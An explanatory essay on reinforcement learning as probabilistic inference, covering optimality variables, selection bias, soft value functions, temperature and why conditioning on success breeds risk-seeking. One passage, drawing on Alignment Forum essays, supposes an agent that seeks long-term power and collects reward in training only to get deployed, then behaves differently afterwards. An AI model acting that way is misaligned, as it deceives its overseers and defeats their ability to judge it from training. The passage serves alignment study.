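# Reward as an observed variable: selection and reward in reinforcement learning as inference

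## Background: reward, conditioning and selection

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make a series of decisions using a numerical score called the reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play board games or control robots, and to adjust language models after their initial training on text. It is usually described as optimisation, where the aim is to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. It can also be described in terms of probability, where one supposes that the behaviour succeeded and works out what it probably was. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) is a tutorial on this second description, which earlier researchers had developed under several names.

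Written this way, high reward looks like a filter on behaviour, similar to the filters statisticians find in their data. Hospital records, for example, cover only people who were ill enough to come to hospital, and anyone who studies those records has to allow for that. Does a trained system that came through the filter of high reward also aim at reward?

### The reinforcement learning problem

An agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. For example, the agent might be a robot that tidies a park. At each step the environment is in some state s (where the robot stands, where the litter lies, what the gripper holds), and the robot takes an action a, such as turning or closing the gripper. The dynamics, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. The reward, r(s, a), is a number for each step, say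 1 if the robot is holding litter and 0 otherwise. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are written θ. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions.

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at every step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the dynamics then lead to the next state. Suppose the robot starts with litter in front of it, the policy closes the gripper with probability 0.8, and the gripper holds the litter with probability 0.9. The trajectory in which the robot ends up with the litter then has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

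The standard objective is to choose θ so as to maximise the expected total reward,

E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the average runs over the trajectories that the policy produces. If the robot's task lasts only two steps, one to grab and one to hold, the policy above has an expected total of 0.72. The best policy always closes the gripper and gets 0.9.

Murphy (2025), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the sum of rewards from a given step onwards the return, and usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Levine leaves discounting out of the derivations because giving every step a small fixed probability of ending the task has the same effect.

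Maximising expected reward does not require the agent to have a goal, although Murphy follows common usage in describing it as the agent's goal. The variable in the formula is θ, which is changed by a learning algorithm that Murphy represents with a separate symbol from the policy. A policy with a high expected reward might belong to a careful planner that takes the reward into account, or it might be a fixed set of reflexes that happens to suit the park.

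### Conditioning and Bayes' rule

To condition on an event is to discard every possibility in which the event did not happen and rescale the rest so that the probabilities again sum to one. Bayes' rule gives the result:

P(cause | event) = P(event | cause) × P(cause) / P(event).

P(cause), the probability before the observation, is the prior, and the left-hand side is the posterior. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) uses the example of a car that starts only if its battery is charged and its starter works. If each part independently has a 10% chance of being faulty, 19% of cars fail to start (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A dead battery always prevents the car from starting, so the probability of a dead battery, given that the car failed to start, is 1 × 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%.

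An estimate depends on the prior as well as the evidence. Murphy illustrates this with a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers whose payout rates the player does not know. At first, the player considers every payout rate equally likely for the first lever, but considers rates near 1/2 more likely for the second. Both levers start with an expected payout rate of 1/2, but a single win raises it to 2/3 for the first lever and only 3/5 for the second, because the player's initial belief about the second was firmer.

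A graphical model is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. For the car, arrows run from "battery" and "starter" into "car starts". For a reinforcement learning problem, they run from each state and action into the next state. Given the diagram and its probabilities, we can use general-purpose methods to infer the unobserved variables from the observed ones. Levine adds a yes/no variable to each step, recording whether the step was optimal, and conditions on "yes".

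### Selection variables and selection bias

A mechanic sees only the cars that failed to start. Battery faults and starter faults are independent among cars in general, but not among the cars in the garage. There, if the starter works, the battery must be dead, and if the starter is broken, the chance of a dead battery drops back to 10%. Selecting for cars that failed also changes the effect of a repair. Putting a charged battery into a randomly chosen car gives a 90% chance that it will start, but in the garage the chance is 47% because so many of the cars there have a broken starter. Chen and colleagues stress that the mechanic may not even know about this selection, and that a model that ignores it will still give the wrong answer about these cars.

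A yes/no selection variable S records whether a unit, such as a car, a person or a trajectory, was kept. Analysing only the kept units means conditioning on S = 1.

The effect has been familiar since Joseph Berkson described it in hospital patients in 1946. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* illustrates it with a university that admits students with high academic ability, high sporting ability or both. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, that a fifth of them are strong academically and a fifth strong at sport, and that the two strengths are independent. The table shows the outcome under this rule and under a gentler one, which gives applicants with neither strength a 10% chance of admission and doubles that chance for each strength.

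| Applicant's strengths | Applicants | Admitted: either strength suffices | Admitted: each strength doubles the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 40 | 16 |
| Academic only | 160 | 160 | 32 |
| Sporting only | 160 | 160 | 32 |
| Neither | 640 | 0 | 64 |
| Total | 1,000 | 360 | 144 |

Under the either-strength rule, 20% of the admitted athletes are strong academically, compared with 100% of the admitted non-athletes. A visitor to the campus would conclude that athletes tend to be weaker students, although athletic and academic strength were independent among the applicants.

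*A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) identifies conditioning on a common effect as the structure behind such cases. Academic and sporting ability both influence admission, so they become associated when we look only at admitted students. Statisticians call the common effect a collider because two arrows meet there in a causal diagram. In confounding, by contrast, a common cause produces the association. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes an example of selection bias from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The people tested were mostly either severely ill or health workers who took tests routinely, so in those data, working in health care seemed to protect against severe disease.

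Not every filter creates a false association, though. Under the doubling rule in the table, a third of the admitted athletes are strong academically, and so are a third of the admitted non-athletes. Both strengths have become more common, up from a fifth, but they are still independent. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, prove the general result. They write the probability of selection as an exponential,

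P(S = 1 | X, Y) = exp(δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY),

and show that, for a yes/no outcome Y, selection multiplies the odds ratio between X and Y by exp(δ₃). If the two traits do not interact in the exponent, so that δ₃ = 0, the odds ratio stays as it was. This is worth remembering because Levine's optimality variable has the same exponential form, with the reward as the exponent.

It also helps to have a measure of how far a filter moves a population. The KL divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is

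D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log [ q(x) / p(x) ].

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as q puts weight on outcomes that p makes unlikely. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the applicants is 1.02 for the students admitted under the either-strength rule and 0.10 for those admitted under the doubling rule. The order of the arguments matters. The divergence of the applicants from the either-strength students is infinite, because the applicants include 640 people of a kind that the admitted group does not contain. Levine uses KL divergence to measure the gap between the trajectories that a policy produces and those that conditioning on success would give.

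### Being kept and being copied

In evolutionary biology, a type is selected if it leaves more copies, which differs from the statistical sense of a unit being kept in a sample. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) defines the fitness of a parent as its lineage's share of the next population divided by its share of the present one. Selection is then the covariance between fitness and a trait, which is one of the two terms in the Price equation for evolutionary change.

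For a single round, the arithmetic is the same in both cases. Bayes' rule multiplies the share of each type by P(S = 1 | type) / P(S = 1). This ratio meets Gardner's definition of fitness because it is never negative and averages one across the population. Students with both strengths make up 4% of the applicants and 11% of the either-strength class, so their "fitness" is about 2.8.

Keeping and copying give different results over many rounds. Keeping can only select from what is already there, so an admissions rule cannot produce a kind of student who did not apply. Copying can produce something new, because offspring may differ from their parents and the next round of selection acts on those differences. Reinforcement learning includes both. Generating a fixed batch of trajectories and throwing away the low-scoring ones is keeping. An algorithm that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent,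 lets the updated policy act again and scores the new attempts is closer to copying, and it can arrive at behaviour that was extremely rare at the start.

### Three places where conditioning on success can occur

One such place is inside a planning agent. If the park robot has a model of the dynamics, it can assume that the litter will end up in the bin and infer which actions are likely given that outcome. Levine shows that when the dynamics are deterministic, finding the most probable trajectory given success is equivalent to ordinary planning. The success is hypothetical at this stage, and the agent itself represents it.

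Conditioning can also occur in training, where the robot need not represent success at all. It makes many attempts, and the learning algorithm strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describes this in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that influence its actions and can gain or lose influence in training. In its example, a circuit makes grabbing more likely when litter is near, and training increases the circuit's influence if grabbing near litter brings high reward. The essay compares this process to Bayesian updating, with the patterns that are likely before selection as the prior, but calls the analogy rough.

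Finally, an observer can do the conditioning by watching the robot and asking which goal would make its behaviour probable. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Levine lists among the uses of the inference view, infers a reward function from behaviour in this way. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* proposes doing the same for language models, reconstructing a model's implicit principles from its behaviour, its explanations and traces of its internal workings.

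The unknowns are actions for the planner, cognitive patterns for the training process, and goals for the observer, so a conclusion about one doesn't automatically apply to another. For example, a planner that picks its actions by conditioning on high reward reasons about reward, but if training picked the planner by conditioning on high reward, the planner could be reasoning about something else.

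The central question is whether a trained agent aims at reward if reward works like a selection variable. A university that admits athletes will get some who took up running to win a place and some who just like running, and no one can tell them apart from the admissions records. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the Alignment Forum essay, makes a similar point about AI. One agent might pursue reward for its own sake, another might want long-term power and collect reward as a means of getting deployed, and a third might have a mix of narrower aims that fit its training tasks. All three could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards.

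Levine's tutorial is about algorithms and does not discuss the motives of trained agents. The account of motives as products of selection comes from the two essays. Showing whether the tutorial's mathematics supports the essays' claims requires an argument, which has to start with what Levine's model assumes about reward.

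## Reward as the probability of an observed event

The graphical model of states, actions and dynamics covers everything that can happen in the park, but nothing in it favours a clean park over a dirty one. The preference comes in through the yes/no variable that Levine adds to each step. This optimality variable, Oₜ, equals 1 if step t was optimal, and the reward sets its probability:

p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp( r(sₜ, aₜ) ).

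A step with a reward of 0 is certain to be optimal. The probability that a step is optimal falls to 0.37 for a reward of −1 and to 0.05 for a reward of −3. Rewards in this model are therefore penalties, and zero is the highest possible reward. Levine concedes that the formula may look arbitrary at first, but defends it by its consequences.

### The trajectories that remain

Suppose now that every step was optimal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory τ is then proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability that all of its steps were optimal. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the rewards add up:

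p(τ | O₁ = … = O_T = 1) ∝ [ p(s₁) ∏ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ] × exp( Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ).

The term in square brackets is the probability that the environment responds to the actions in this way. The actions have no factor because Levine assumes that they are all equally likely beforehand. If the dynamics are deterministic, the bracketed term is the same for every possible trajectory and zero for the rest. The probability of a possible trajectory then depends only on its total reward, and falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each unit of reward lost.

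For example, suppose the park robot carries litter to a bin by making two turns, each left or right. Turning left twice follows the path to the bin with no penalty. Turning right first takes the robot across wet grass, with a penalty of 1. From the grass, a left turn reaches the bin with no further penalty, and a right turn goes through a flower bed, with a further penalty of 2. Turning left and then right is impossible because a fence blocks the way. The three feasible trajectories have total rewards of 0, −1 and −3, and their exponentials are 1, 0.37 and 0.05. Dividing by their sum, 1.42, gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

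Filtering random attempts would produce the same numbers. Suppose the robot turns at random in 1,000 attempts, about 250 for each combination, and each feasible attempt is kept with a probability equal to the exponential of its total reward. We would keep all 250 attempts along the path, about 92 of those that crossed the grass, and about 12 of those that went through the flower bed. Of these 354 attempts, 71% kept to the path. Levine does not mention selection bias, but "every step was optimal" has the same role here as "S = 1" had in the university's admissions.

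The result on the exponential form of selection also applies here. If each turn had its own separate penalty, the exponent would have no interaction term, and the two turns would be as independent among the survivors as among the attempts. In the park, the penalty for the second turn depends on the first, so the two turns are associated among the survivors.

### Working backwards from the end

Listing every trajectory is practical for two turns. A robot with four actions and 50 steps has about 10³⁰ possible sequences, so Levine uses a standard method for chains of variables, which starts at the last step and works backwards. The backward message

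βₜ(s, a) = p(Oₜ = … = O_T = 1 | sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

is the probability that every step from t onwards is optimal if the agent is in state s and takes action a. Averaging it over the actions gives βₜ(s), the same probability for the state alone. At the last step the message is simply exp(r). At each earlier step it is exp(r) multiplied by the average message of the states that may come next.

We then use Bayes' rule to compute a policy from the messages. The probability of an action, given that this step and all later ones are optimal, is proportional to βₜ(s, a) / βₜ(s). We can ignore whether earlier steps were optimal, because the action doesn't depend on the past once we know the current state.

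The equations become more familiar in logarithms. Levine writes Q(s, a) for the logarithm of βₜ(s, a) and V(s) for the logarithm of βₜ(s). In ordinary reinforcement learning, these letters stand for the value of taking an action and the value of being in a state. With deterministic dynamics, where action a leads to state s′, and leaving out a constant that comes from the equal prior probabilities, we get

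Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′),

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ).

The first line is the usual Bellman equation, which computes the value of an action from its reward and the value of the state it leads to. The second line replaces the usual V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), the value of the best action, with a log-sum-exp, which is a soft maximum. It is never below the largest Q and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. For instance, Q values of 10 and 5 give 10.007, while two Q values of 10 give 10.69. This is why Q and V are called the soft Q-function and soft value function.

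On the wet grass, the robot's two Q values are 0 and −2, so the soft value of the grass is 0.127. At the start, turning left has a Q of 0, and turning right has a Q of −1 + 0.127 = −0.873. The soft value of the start is therefore 0.349, and under the policy the robot turns left with probability exp(0 − 0.349), or 0.71. If it reaches the grass, it turns left there with probability 0.88. Multiplying the probabilities along each route gives 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 again.

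The grass has a positive soft value even though no route from there can earn more than 0. The excess comes from the number of ways to continue, which is two from the grass and one from the path.

When the dynamics are stochastic, exact conditioning makes the policy risk-seeking, so Levine has to hold the dynamics fixed to recover equations of this form.

### Reward plus entropy

The robot that conditions on success still walks through the flower bed about 4% of the time. It is plainly not maximising expected reward, and Levine asks which objective it does optimise. To find out, he treats the policy as adjustable and measures the KL divergence of its trajectories from the posterior. With deterministic dynamics, the logarithm of a trajectory's posterior probability is its total reward minus a constant, log Z, where Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over the feasible trajectories. The logarithm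 of its probability under the policy is the sum of log π(aₜ | sₜ). The divergence is therefore

D = log Z − E[ Σ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ].

Minimising D maximises the expectation. The average of −log π(a | s) over the actions is the entropy of the policy in that state. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action, and it reaches the logarithm of the number of actions if the policy takes them all equally often. Conditioning on optimality thus maximises expected reward plus entropy, which is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

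In the park, the posterior has an expected reward of −0.36 and an entropy of 0.71, for a total of 0.35. A robot that always keeps to the path has an expected reward and an entropy of 0, for a total of 0. One that takes the three routes equally often has an expected reward of −1.33 and an entropy of 1.10, for a total of −0.23. The best total, 0.35, is also the soft value of the starting point.

Many practical algorithms add a bonus for acting randomly in the states the agent visits, to stop the policy from settling too early on one action. Levine points out that this differs from the maximum-entropy objective, under which the agent also steers towards states where it can act randomly without losing much reward. The extra 0.127 for the grass is a small example of this.

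### Temperature

Dividing the reward by a temperature α before exponentiating gives p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r / α). The objective becomes expected reward plus α times the entropy, so α sets the balance between reward and randomness. The table shows the effect of α on the robot.

| Temperature | Path (0) | Grass (−1) | Flower bed (−3) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 | −1.18 |
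| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | −0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 | −0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 10⁻¹³ | −0.00005 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the soft maximum becomes an ordinary maximum, and the problem reduces to ordinary reward maximisation. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that lowering the temperature never reduces the expected return, and that the shortfall from the best policy is at most α log|A| / (1 − γ), where α is the temperature, |A| the number of actions and γ the discount factor. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the shortfall is at most 1.4 at a temperature of 0.1, and 0.14 at 0.01.

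The temperature is redundant, because halving it has the same effect as doubling every reward. Pitis notes that one can therefore infer only the ratio of reward to temperature from an agent's choices. Levine observes that a prior favoring some actions over others can likewise be absorbed into the reward. Doubling an action's prior probability has the same effect as adding 0.69 to its reward, and the two cannot be distinguished from the final policy.

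Repeated filtering also lowers the temperature. If the robot starts from the probabilities 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 and applies the same filter again, each trajectory's weight becomes the exponential of twice its reward, which gives the row for temperature 0.5. Ten rounds give the row for 0.1. A good deal of bad behaviour remains after one round, but further rounds concentrate the probability on the trajectory with the highest reward.

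*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) sorts the main reinforcement learning algorithms by how well they fit this framework. Computing the messages exactly gives soft value iteration, and approximating them with neural networks gives soft actor-critic, a common method in robotics. Standard Q-learning fits only in the limit of zero temperature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Rawat describes as the default for large-scale work, fits only partly. Each of its updates resembles a maximum-entropy problem with the old policy as the prior, but the overall target is still ordinary reward.

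### What the optimality variable stands for

In statistics, a variable counts as observed when its value is held fixed in the calculation. O counts as observed because the modeller fixes its value by assumption, although nobody observes it. The robot has no sensor for O, and O does not appear in any record of the robot's attempts.

O also cannot be an event unless every reward is zero or negative. The robot in the earlier example received a reward of 1 for holding litter, and exp(1) is 2.7, which is not a probability. Levine solves this by subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward, so that the robot receives 0 for holding litter and −1 for not holding it. In a task of fixed length, this does not change the policy. Subtracting another 5 from every reward would not change it either, although the probability that a randomly turning robot is "optimal" at both steps would fall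 from 35% to about 0.0016%. The policy depends only on the ratios between these probabilities, and their absolute values have no meaning.

Levine also describes a version that doesn't restrict the rewards. It replaces the probability with an undirected factor, which assigns a positive weight that can exceed one to each state and action. If the weights are exp(r), O can be removed without changing the policy. Levine calls the choice between the versions a notational convenience and keeps O because it makes the derivation clearer.

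This limits what we can learn about an agent from the model. An agent, such as a robot that runs on fixed reflexes, can follow the resulting policy exactly without representing O or the reward. The derivation includes the phrase "given that this step was optimal", but the robot has no such belief.

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, avoids the variable in another way, by treating the policy as the unknown and weighting each policy by the exponential of its expected return. For a single choice with fixed rewards, the result matches Levine's, but the two differ when rewards are random.

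### Why an exponential?

Rawat calls the formula for O "a modeling assumption, not a derivation from first principles", chosen so that the posterior yields maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Pitis agrees that the inference framework does not justify the formula, and tries to justify it from axioms about choice.

The central axiom is that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their Q values, not on which other actions are available. ψ(d) denotes this ratio when the difference is d. For three actions a, b and c, the ratio of a to b multiplied by the ratio of b to c equals the ratio of a to c. Hence ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ is the difference in Q value between a and b, and d₂ is the difference between b and c. If better actions are always more probable, only an exponential satisfies this equation.

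The entropy term needs a further axiom, that the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed. Pitis acknowledges that this assumption is strong and that much of the derivation depends on it. On this account, the entropy bonus is the value of being able to choose rather than having the same mixture of outcomes imposed from outside.

These axioms have a known weakness. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among 11 equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The exponential rule gives the paraphrases together 91% of the probability and the other reply 9%. The same would happen to the robot if its map showed the wet grass as ten routes instead of one. When we condition on success, the probability of a behaviour depends on how many trajectories represent it as well as on their reward, so the modeller's way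 of dividing up behaviour acts as a hidden prior.

Economists derived the same equations without using an event. Their models of repeated choice assume that each option carries a hidden bonus, known to the person choosing but not to the economist, and that the person always takes the option that is best with its bonus included. If the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, the choices look random to the economist, and their probabilities have the exponential form. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the average bonus of the chosen option is −log π(a | s) multiplied by a scale factor, so the entropy term equals the expected hidden part of the reward.

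An economist watching the robot would therefore conclude that it enters the flower bed on the rare occasions when the flower bed has a hidden attraction, worth about 3.35 on average. The same equations describe a robot that acts partly at random and one that never does, because they specify how often the robot takes each route but not why.

### Starting from preferences

Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, start with the probabilities of actions and treat rewards as a roundabout way of writing them down, whereas Levine starts with rewards and derives the probabilities from them.

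In Tolpin and Dobkin's story, Alice goes to the first of two bars 55% of the time. A reward maximiser would always go to the better bar, so the usual approach treats Alice's visits to the second bar as errors. Tolpin and Dobkin reply that she may like loud company on some evenings and a quiet book on others. Similarly, Bob eats scrambled eggs on about 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest, and he would be less happy if someone "optimised" his breakfast to eggs every day.

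The rewards then follow from the preferences as log-odds. Alice's reward for the first bar exceeds her reward for the second by log(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.2. If she also wants to meet Bob, her reward for meeting him comes from the probability that she would pick his bar if she knew where he was going and had no other preference. If that probability is 0.9, the reward is log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2. If she believes that Bob goes to the first bar 55% of the time, including both rewards raises her own probability of going there from 55% to 60%.

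Tolpin and Dobkin conjecture that all preferences are probabilistic in this way, and that a reward maximiser approximates the true distribution of behaviour by its most likely value. This is persuasive for choices like what to eat for breakfast, but much less so for chess or trading, where one outcome is better. Their answer, that people invented the rewards in games and trade too, does not show that a trader would prefer to lose money some of the time. But their argument does show that the mathematics does little to establish whether reward or behaviour comes first, because the same numbers can describe a reward that produced the behaviour or summarise behaviour that arose in some other way.

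### Success as a real event

The event can also be something that actually happens. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) ask what the variable and its probability represent, and propose letting the user choose an event, such as "the litter is in the bin". The reward is then the logarithm of the event's probability. The agent does not have to observe the event, but it needs an estimate of how likely the event is. For example, a cleaning robot gets no direct signal that a room is clean, so it has to estimate the probability that it is.

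When reward is the probability of a real event, we also have to decide when the event should happen. Levine's model requires success at every step, which suits a task like balancing on a unicycle. For reaching a goal, it makes more sense to require success at least once. These two criteria can rank plans differently. Suppose one plan has success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at its two steps, and another has 0.5 at both. The second plan is more likely to succeed at both steps (0.25 against 0.09), but the first is more likely to succeed at least once (0.91 against 0.75).

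The absolute probabilities also matter when one success is enough. Halving all of them then shrinks the first plan's advantage from 21% to 9%, whereas it leaves the ratio between the two plans unchanged if success must come at every step. One can be wrong about the probability of an event that can really occur, but not about that of Levine's optimality variable.

Fu and colleagues tested the two questions on a simulated running robot that had to reach a target. The average distance from the target was almost the same whether they asked for success at every step (1.33) or at least once (1.35). But the robot's closest approach was much nearer when they asked for success at least once (0.97) than at every step (2.01).

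They also had the system learn the event's probability from 500 to 10,000 examples of success, depending on the task. Their method, VICE, repeatedly trains a classifier to tell these examples from the states and actions that the current policy produces, then improves the policy using the classifier's output. They compared VICE with a classifier trained once, on successes and random behaviour, and with ordinary reinforcement learning that received a reward of 1 whenever the agent was actually in the goal region. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, with the method conditioned on success at every step.

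| Task | Classifier trained once | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged "ant" crawling to a place | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE did better than the fixed classifier on all three tasks, although the maze results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. On the two harder tasks, it also did better than the true signal. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the learned probabilities, which guide the agent by rising as it gets closer to the goal, while the true signal stays at zero until the agent reaches it.

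VICE trains its policy on a classifier's estimate of success, which may differ from actual success. Fu and colleagues warn that an agent can learn to exploit a classifier just as it can exploit a hand-written reward. Retraining the classifier on the current policy's behaviour counters this, because states it wrongly labels as successes become new examples of failure.

### Earlier versions of the idea

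Researchers treated reward as a probability well before they settled on the exponential. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) analysed a learning rule that Hinton had proposed in 1989, which can change a policy a great deal in one update. They showed when the rule is guaranteed to increase the average return by relating it to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for models with unobserved variables. The method repeatedly infers those variables under the current settings, then adjusts the settings to make the observed data more probable.

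Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, used no reward. His planner treats the actions as unobserved variables and computes their probabilities given that the agent reaches a goal state within a set number of steps. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that this method requires fixing the number of steps in advance, and that the most probable sequence of actions need not earn the highest expected reward.

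Their own model rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and uses the result directly as the probability of a yes/no reward variable, with no exponential. The task has a random length T, with probability (1 − γ)γᵀ, and the variable appears only at the end. They prove that

P(reward variable = 1) = (1 − γ) × expected discounted return.

The policy that makes the event most probable therefore also maximises ordinary expected return, even when the dynamics involve chance. There is no entropy term because Toussaint and Storkey keep adjusting the policy until success is as probable as possible, rather than adopting the posterior as the final policy. If we rescale the robot's three rewards to 1, 2/3 and 0 and start from equal probabilities, one round of standard expectation-maximisation gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. After ten rounds, the path has a probability of 98%. Toussaint and Storkey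 use a greedier update, which goes straight to the best action.

According to Levine, the exponential form came largely from control theory. Rudolf Kalman showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating a system's path from noisy measurements also solves certain control problems. In 2006 Emanuel Todorov described a class of problems whose equations become linear, and so much easier to solve, when one takes exponentials of the values. Hilbert Kappen developed a continuous-time version. Brian Ziebart's 2010 thesis used the model, without optimality variables, to infer reward functions from observed behaviour. His method also keeps the agent from assuming that random outcomes will be favourable, and Levine shows that it is equivalent to holding the dynamics fixed.

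## Where conditioning on success departs from good choice

In the park so far, each turn had only one possible result. When the results of actions depend on chance, conditioning on success changes the probabilities of both the actions and their results.

Suppose the robot has to cross a stream. Going round by the bridge takes time and gives a reward of −3. If the robot jumps, it lands on the far bank with probability 0.1, for a reward of 0, and falls in with probability 0.9, for a reward of −10. The expected reward of jumping is −9, so the bridge is the better choice.

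### Luck among the survivors

Suppose the robot picks its route at random in 1,000 attempts, and we again keep each attempt with probability equal to the exponential of its reward.

| What happened | Attempts | Chance of keeping | Attempts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed by the bridge | 500 | 0.050 | 24.9 |
| Jumped and landed | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Jumped and fell in | 450 | 0.000045 | 0.02 |

About 67% of the surviving attempts are jumps, and more than 99.9% of those jumps landed. A robot that adopts the posterior as its policy therefore jumps 67% of the time. Its expected reward is −7.0, worse than the −6 it would get by tossing a coin.

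This is selection bias. The robot's choice and its luck both affect whether an attempt survives, so the optimality variable is a collider, and conditioning on it links the two. Anyone who read only the records of the surviving attempts would conclude that jumping is safe. In terms of Levine's soft value function V, the probability of a next state, given that all later steps are optimal, is

p(s′ | s, a, O = 1) = p(s′ | s, a) × exp V(s′) / E[ exp V(s′) ].

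Conditioning on success raises the probability of next states with good prospects and lowers that of states with bad ones. The problem did not show up earlier because deterministic dynamics allow only one next state, which leaves nothing to reweight. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the same bias for goals in general, where conditioning on reaching a goal favours trajectories that reach it by chance, even if the agent could not make that likely.

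Some kinds of luck do not distort the choice. If rain adds a penalty of 2 to either route, dry days become more common among the survivors by the same factor for both routes, so the choice between them stays the same. In terms of the earlier result on exponential selection, rain and route do not interact in the exponent. Luck in landing does interact strongly with the route, because it matters only if the robot jumps.

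### Why the backup seeks risk

With stochastic dynamics, taking the logarithm of the backward message gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp V(s′) ].

The last term of the ordinary Bellman equation is the plain average, E[V(s′)]. Conditioning on success replaces it with log E[exp V(s′)]. Because the exponential curves upwards, this new term is never below the plain average, and it is higher whenever V(s′) is uncertain. For small uncertainties the difference is about half the variance of V(s′), so an action gets a bonus when the value of the next state is less predictable.

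When uncertainty is large, the best outcome dominates the last term. If that outcome has value v and probability p, the term is at least v − log(1/p), however bad the alternatives are. A jump with a one-in-ten chance of landing therefore has a Q value of −2.30, against −3 for the bridge. Even if falling in wrecked the robot and gave a reward of −1,000,000, the robot would still jump 67% of the time. Levine warns that such policies can lead to disastrous outcomes.

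Levine explains that exact conditioning treats the agent as able to change the dynamics, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence of the changed dynamics from the true ones. Raising the chance of landing from 0.1 to nearly 1 adds a KL penalty of about 2.3 and removes an expected penalty of about 9. Exact conditioning therefore favors this change, although no real robot can make it.

The conditioned robot's choices get worse as the temperature falls. It jumps 37% of the time at a temperature of 10, 67% at 1 and 98% at 0.5, and the probability of jumping approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. In the deterministic park, a lower temperature concentrated the probability on the best trajectory, but here it favours the action with the best possible outcome, even though that outcome is rare. The temperature sets both how randomly the robot chooses and how strongly it favours risk, and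 no setting makes it both decisive and prudent.

The exponential causes the preference for risk, but not the bias in the dynamics. Toussaint and Storkey's model, which has no exponential, gives the bridge a success probability of 0.7 and the jump an average of 0.1. After conditioning on success, the robot jumps only 12.5% of the time. This ranks the two actions correctly, but the records are as misleading as before because the only jumps left in them are lucky ones.

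Jumping would be the right choice if "optimal" were a real event with the probabilities in the table and the robot's only goal were to make it happen. Jumping would succeed 10% of the time and the bridge only 5%, so Bayes' rule correctly favors jumping. The problem comes from exponentiating the reward, which makes −10 and −1,000,000 almost equivalent because both become success probabilities close to zero.

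### Letting only the policy change

Levine's repair uses structured variational inference, which replaces a posterior by the closest distribution, in KL divergence, from a restricted family. The family here contains the trajectory distributions that a policy can actually produce:

q(τ) = p(s₁) ∏ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ).

The starting state and the dynamics keep their true probabilities, and only π may vary. Since the same dynamics appear in q and in the model, they cancel when we compare the two. What remains is a lower bound on the log-probability of success,

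log p(O₁ = … = O_T = 1) ≥ E_q[ Σ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ] + constant,

where the constant comes from the equal prior probabilities of the actions. Raising the bound means maximising reward plus entropy, as in the deterministic case, but with chance behaving as it really does.

To find the best π, Levine again works backwards from the last step, where nothing changes. At an earlier step, the policy affects the future only through the states it leads to, and the bound counts those states by their true probabilities. The value of the future therefore enters as a plain average:

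Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ].

The other two equations, for V and π, stay the same. The jump now has a Q value of −9 and the bridge has a Q value of −3, so the robot jumps with probability exp(−9) / (exp(−9) + exp(−3)), or about 0.25%. Its expected reward is −3.01.

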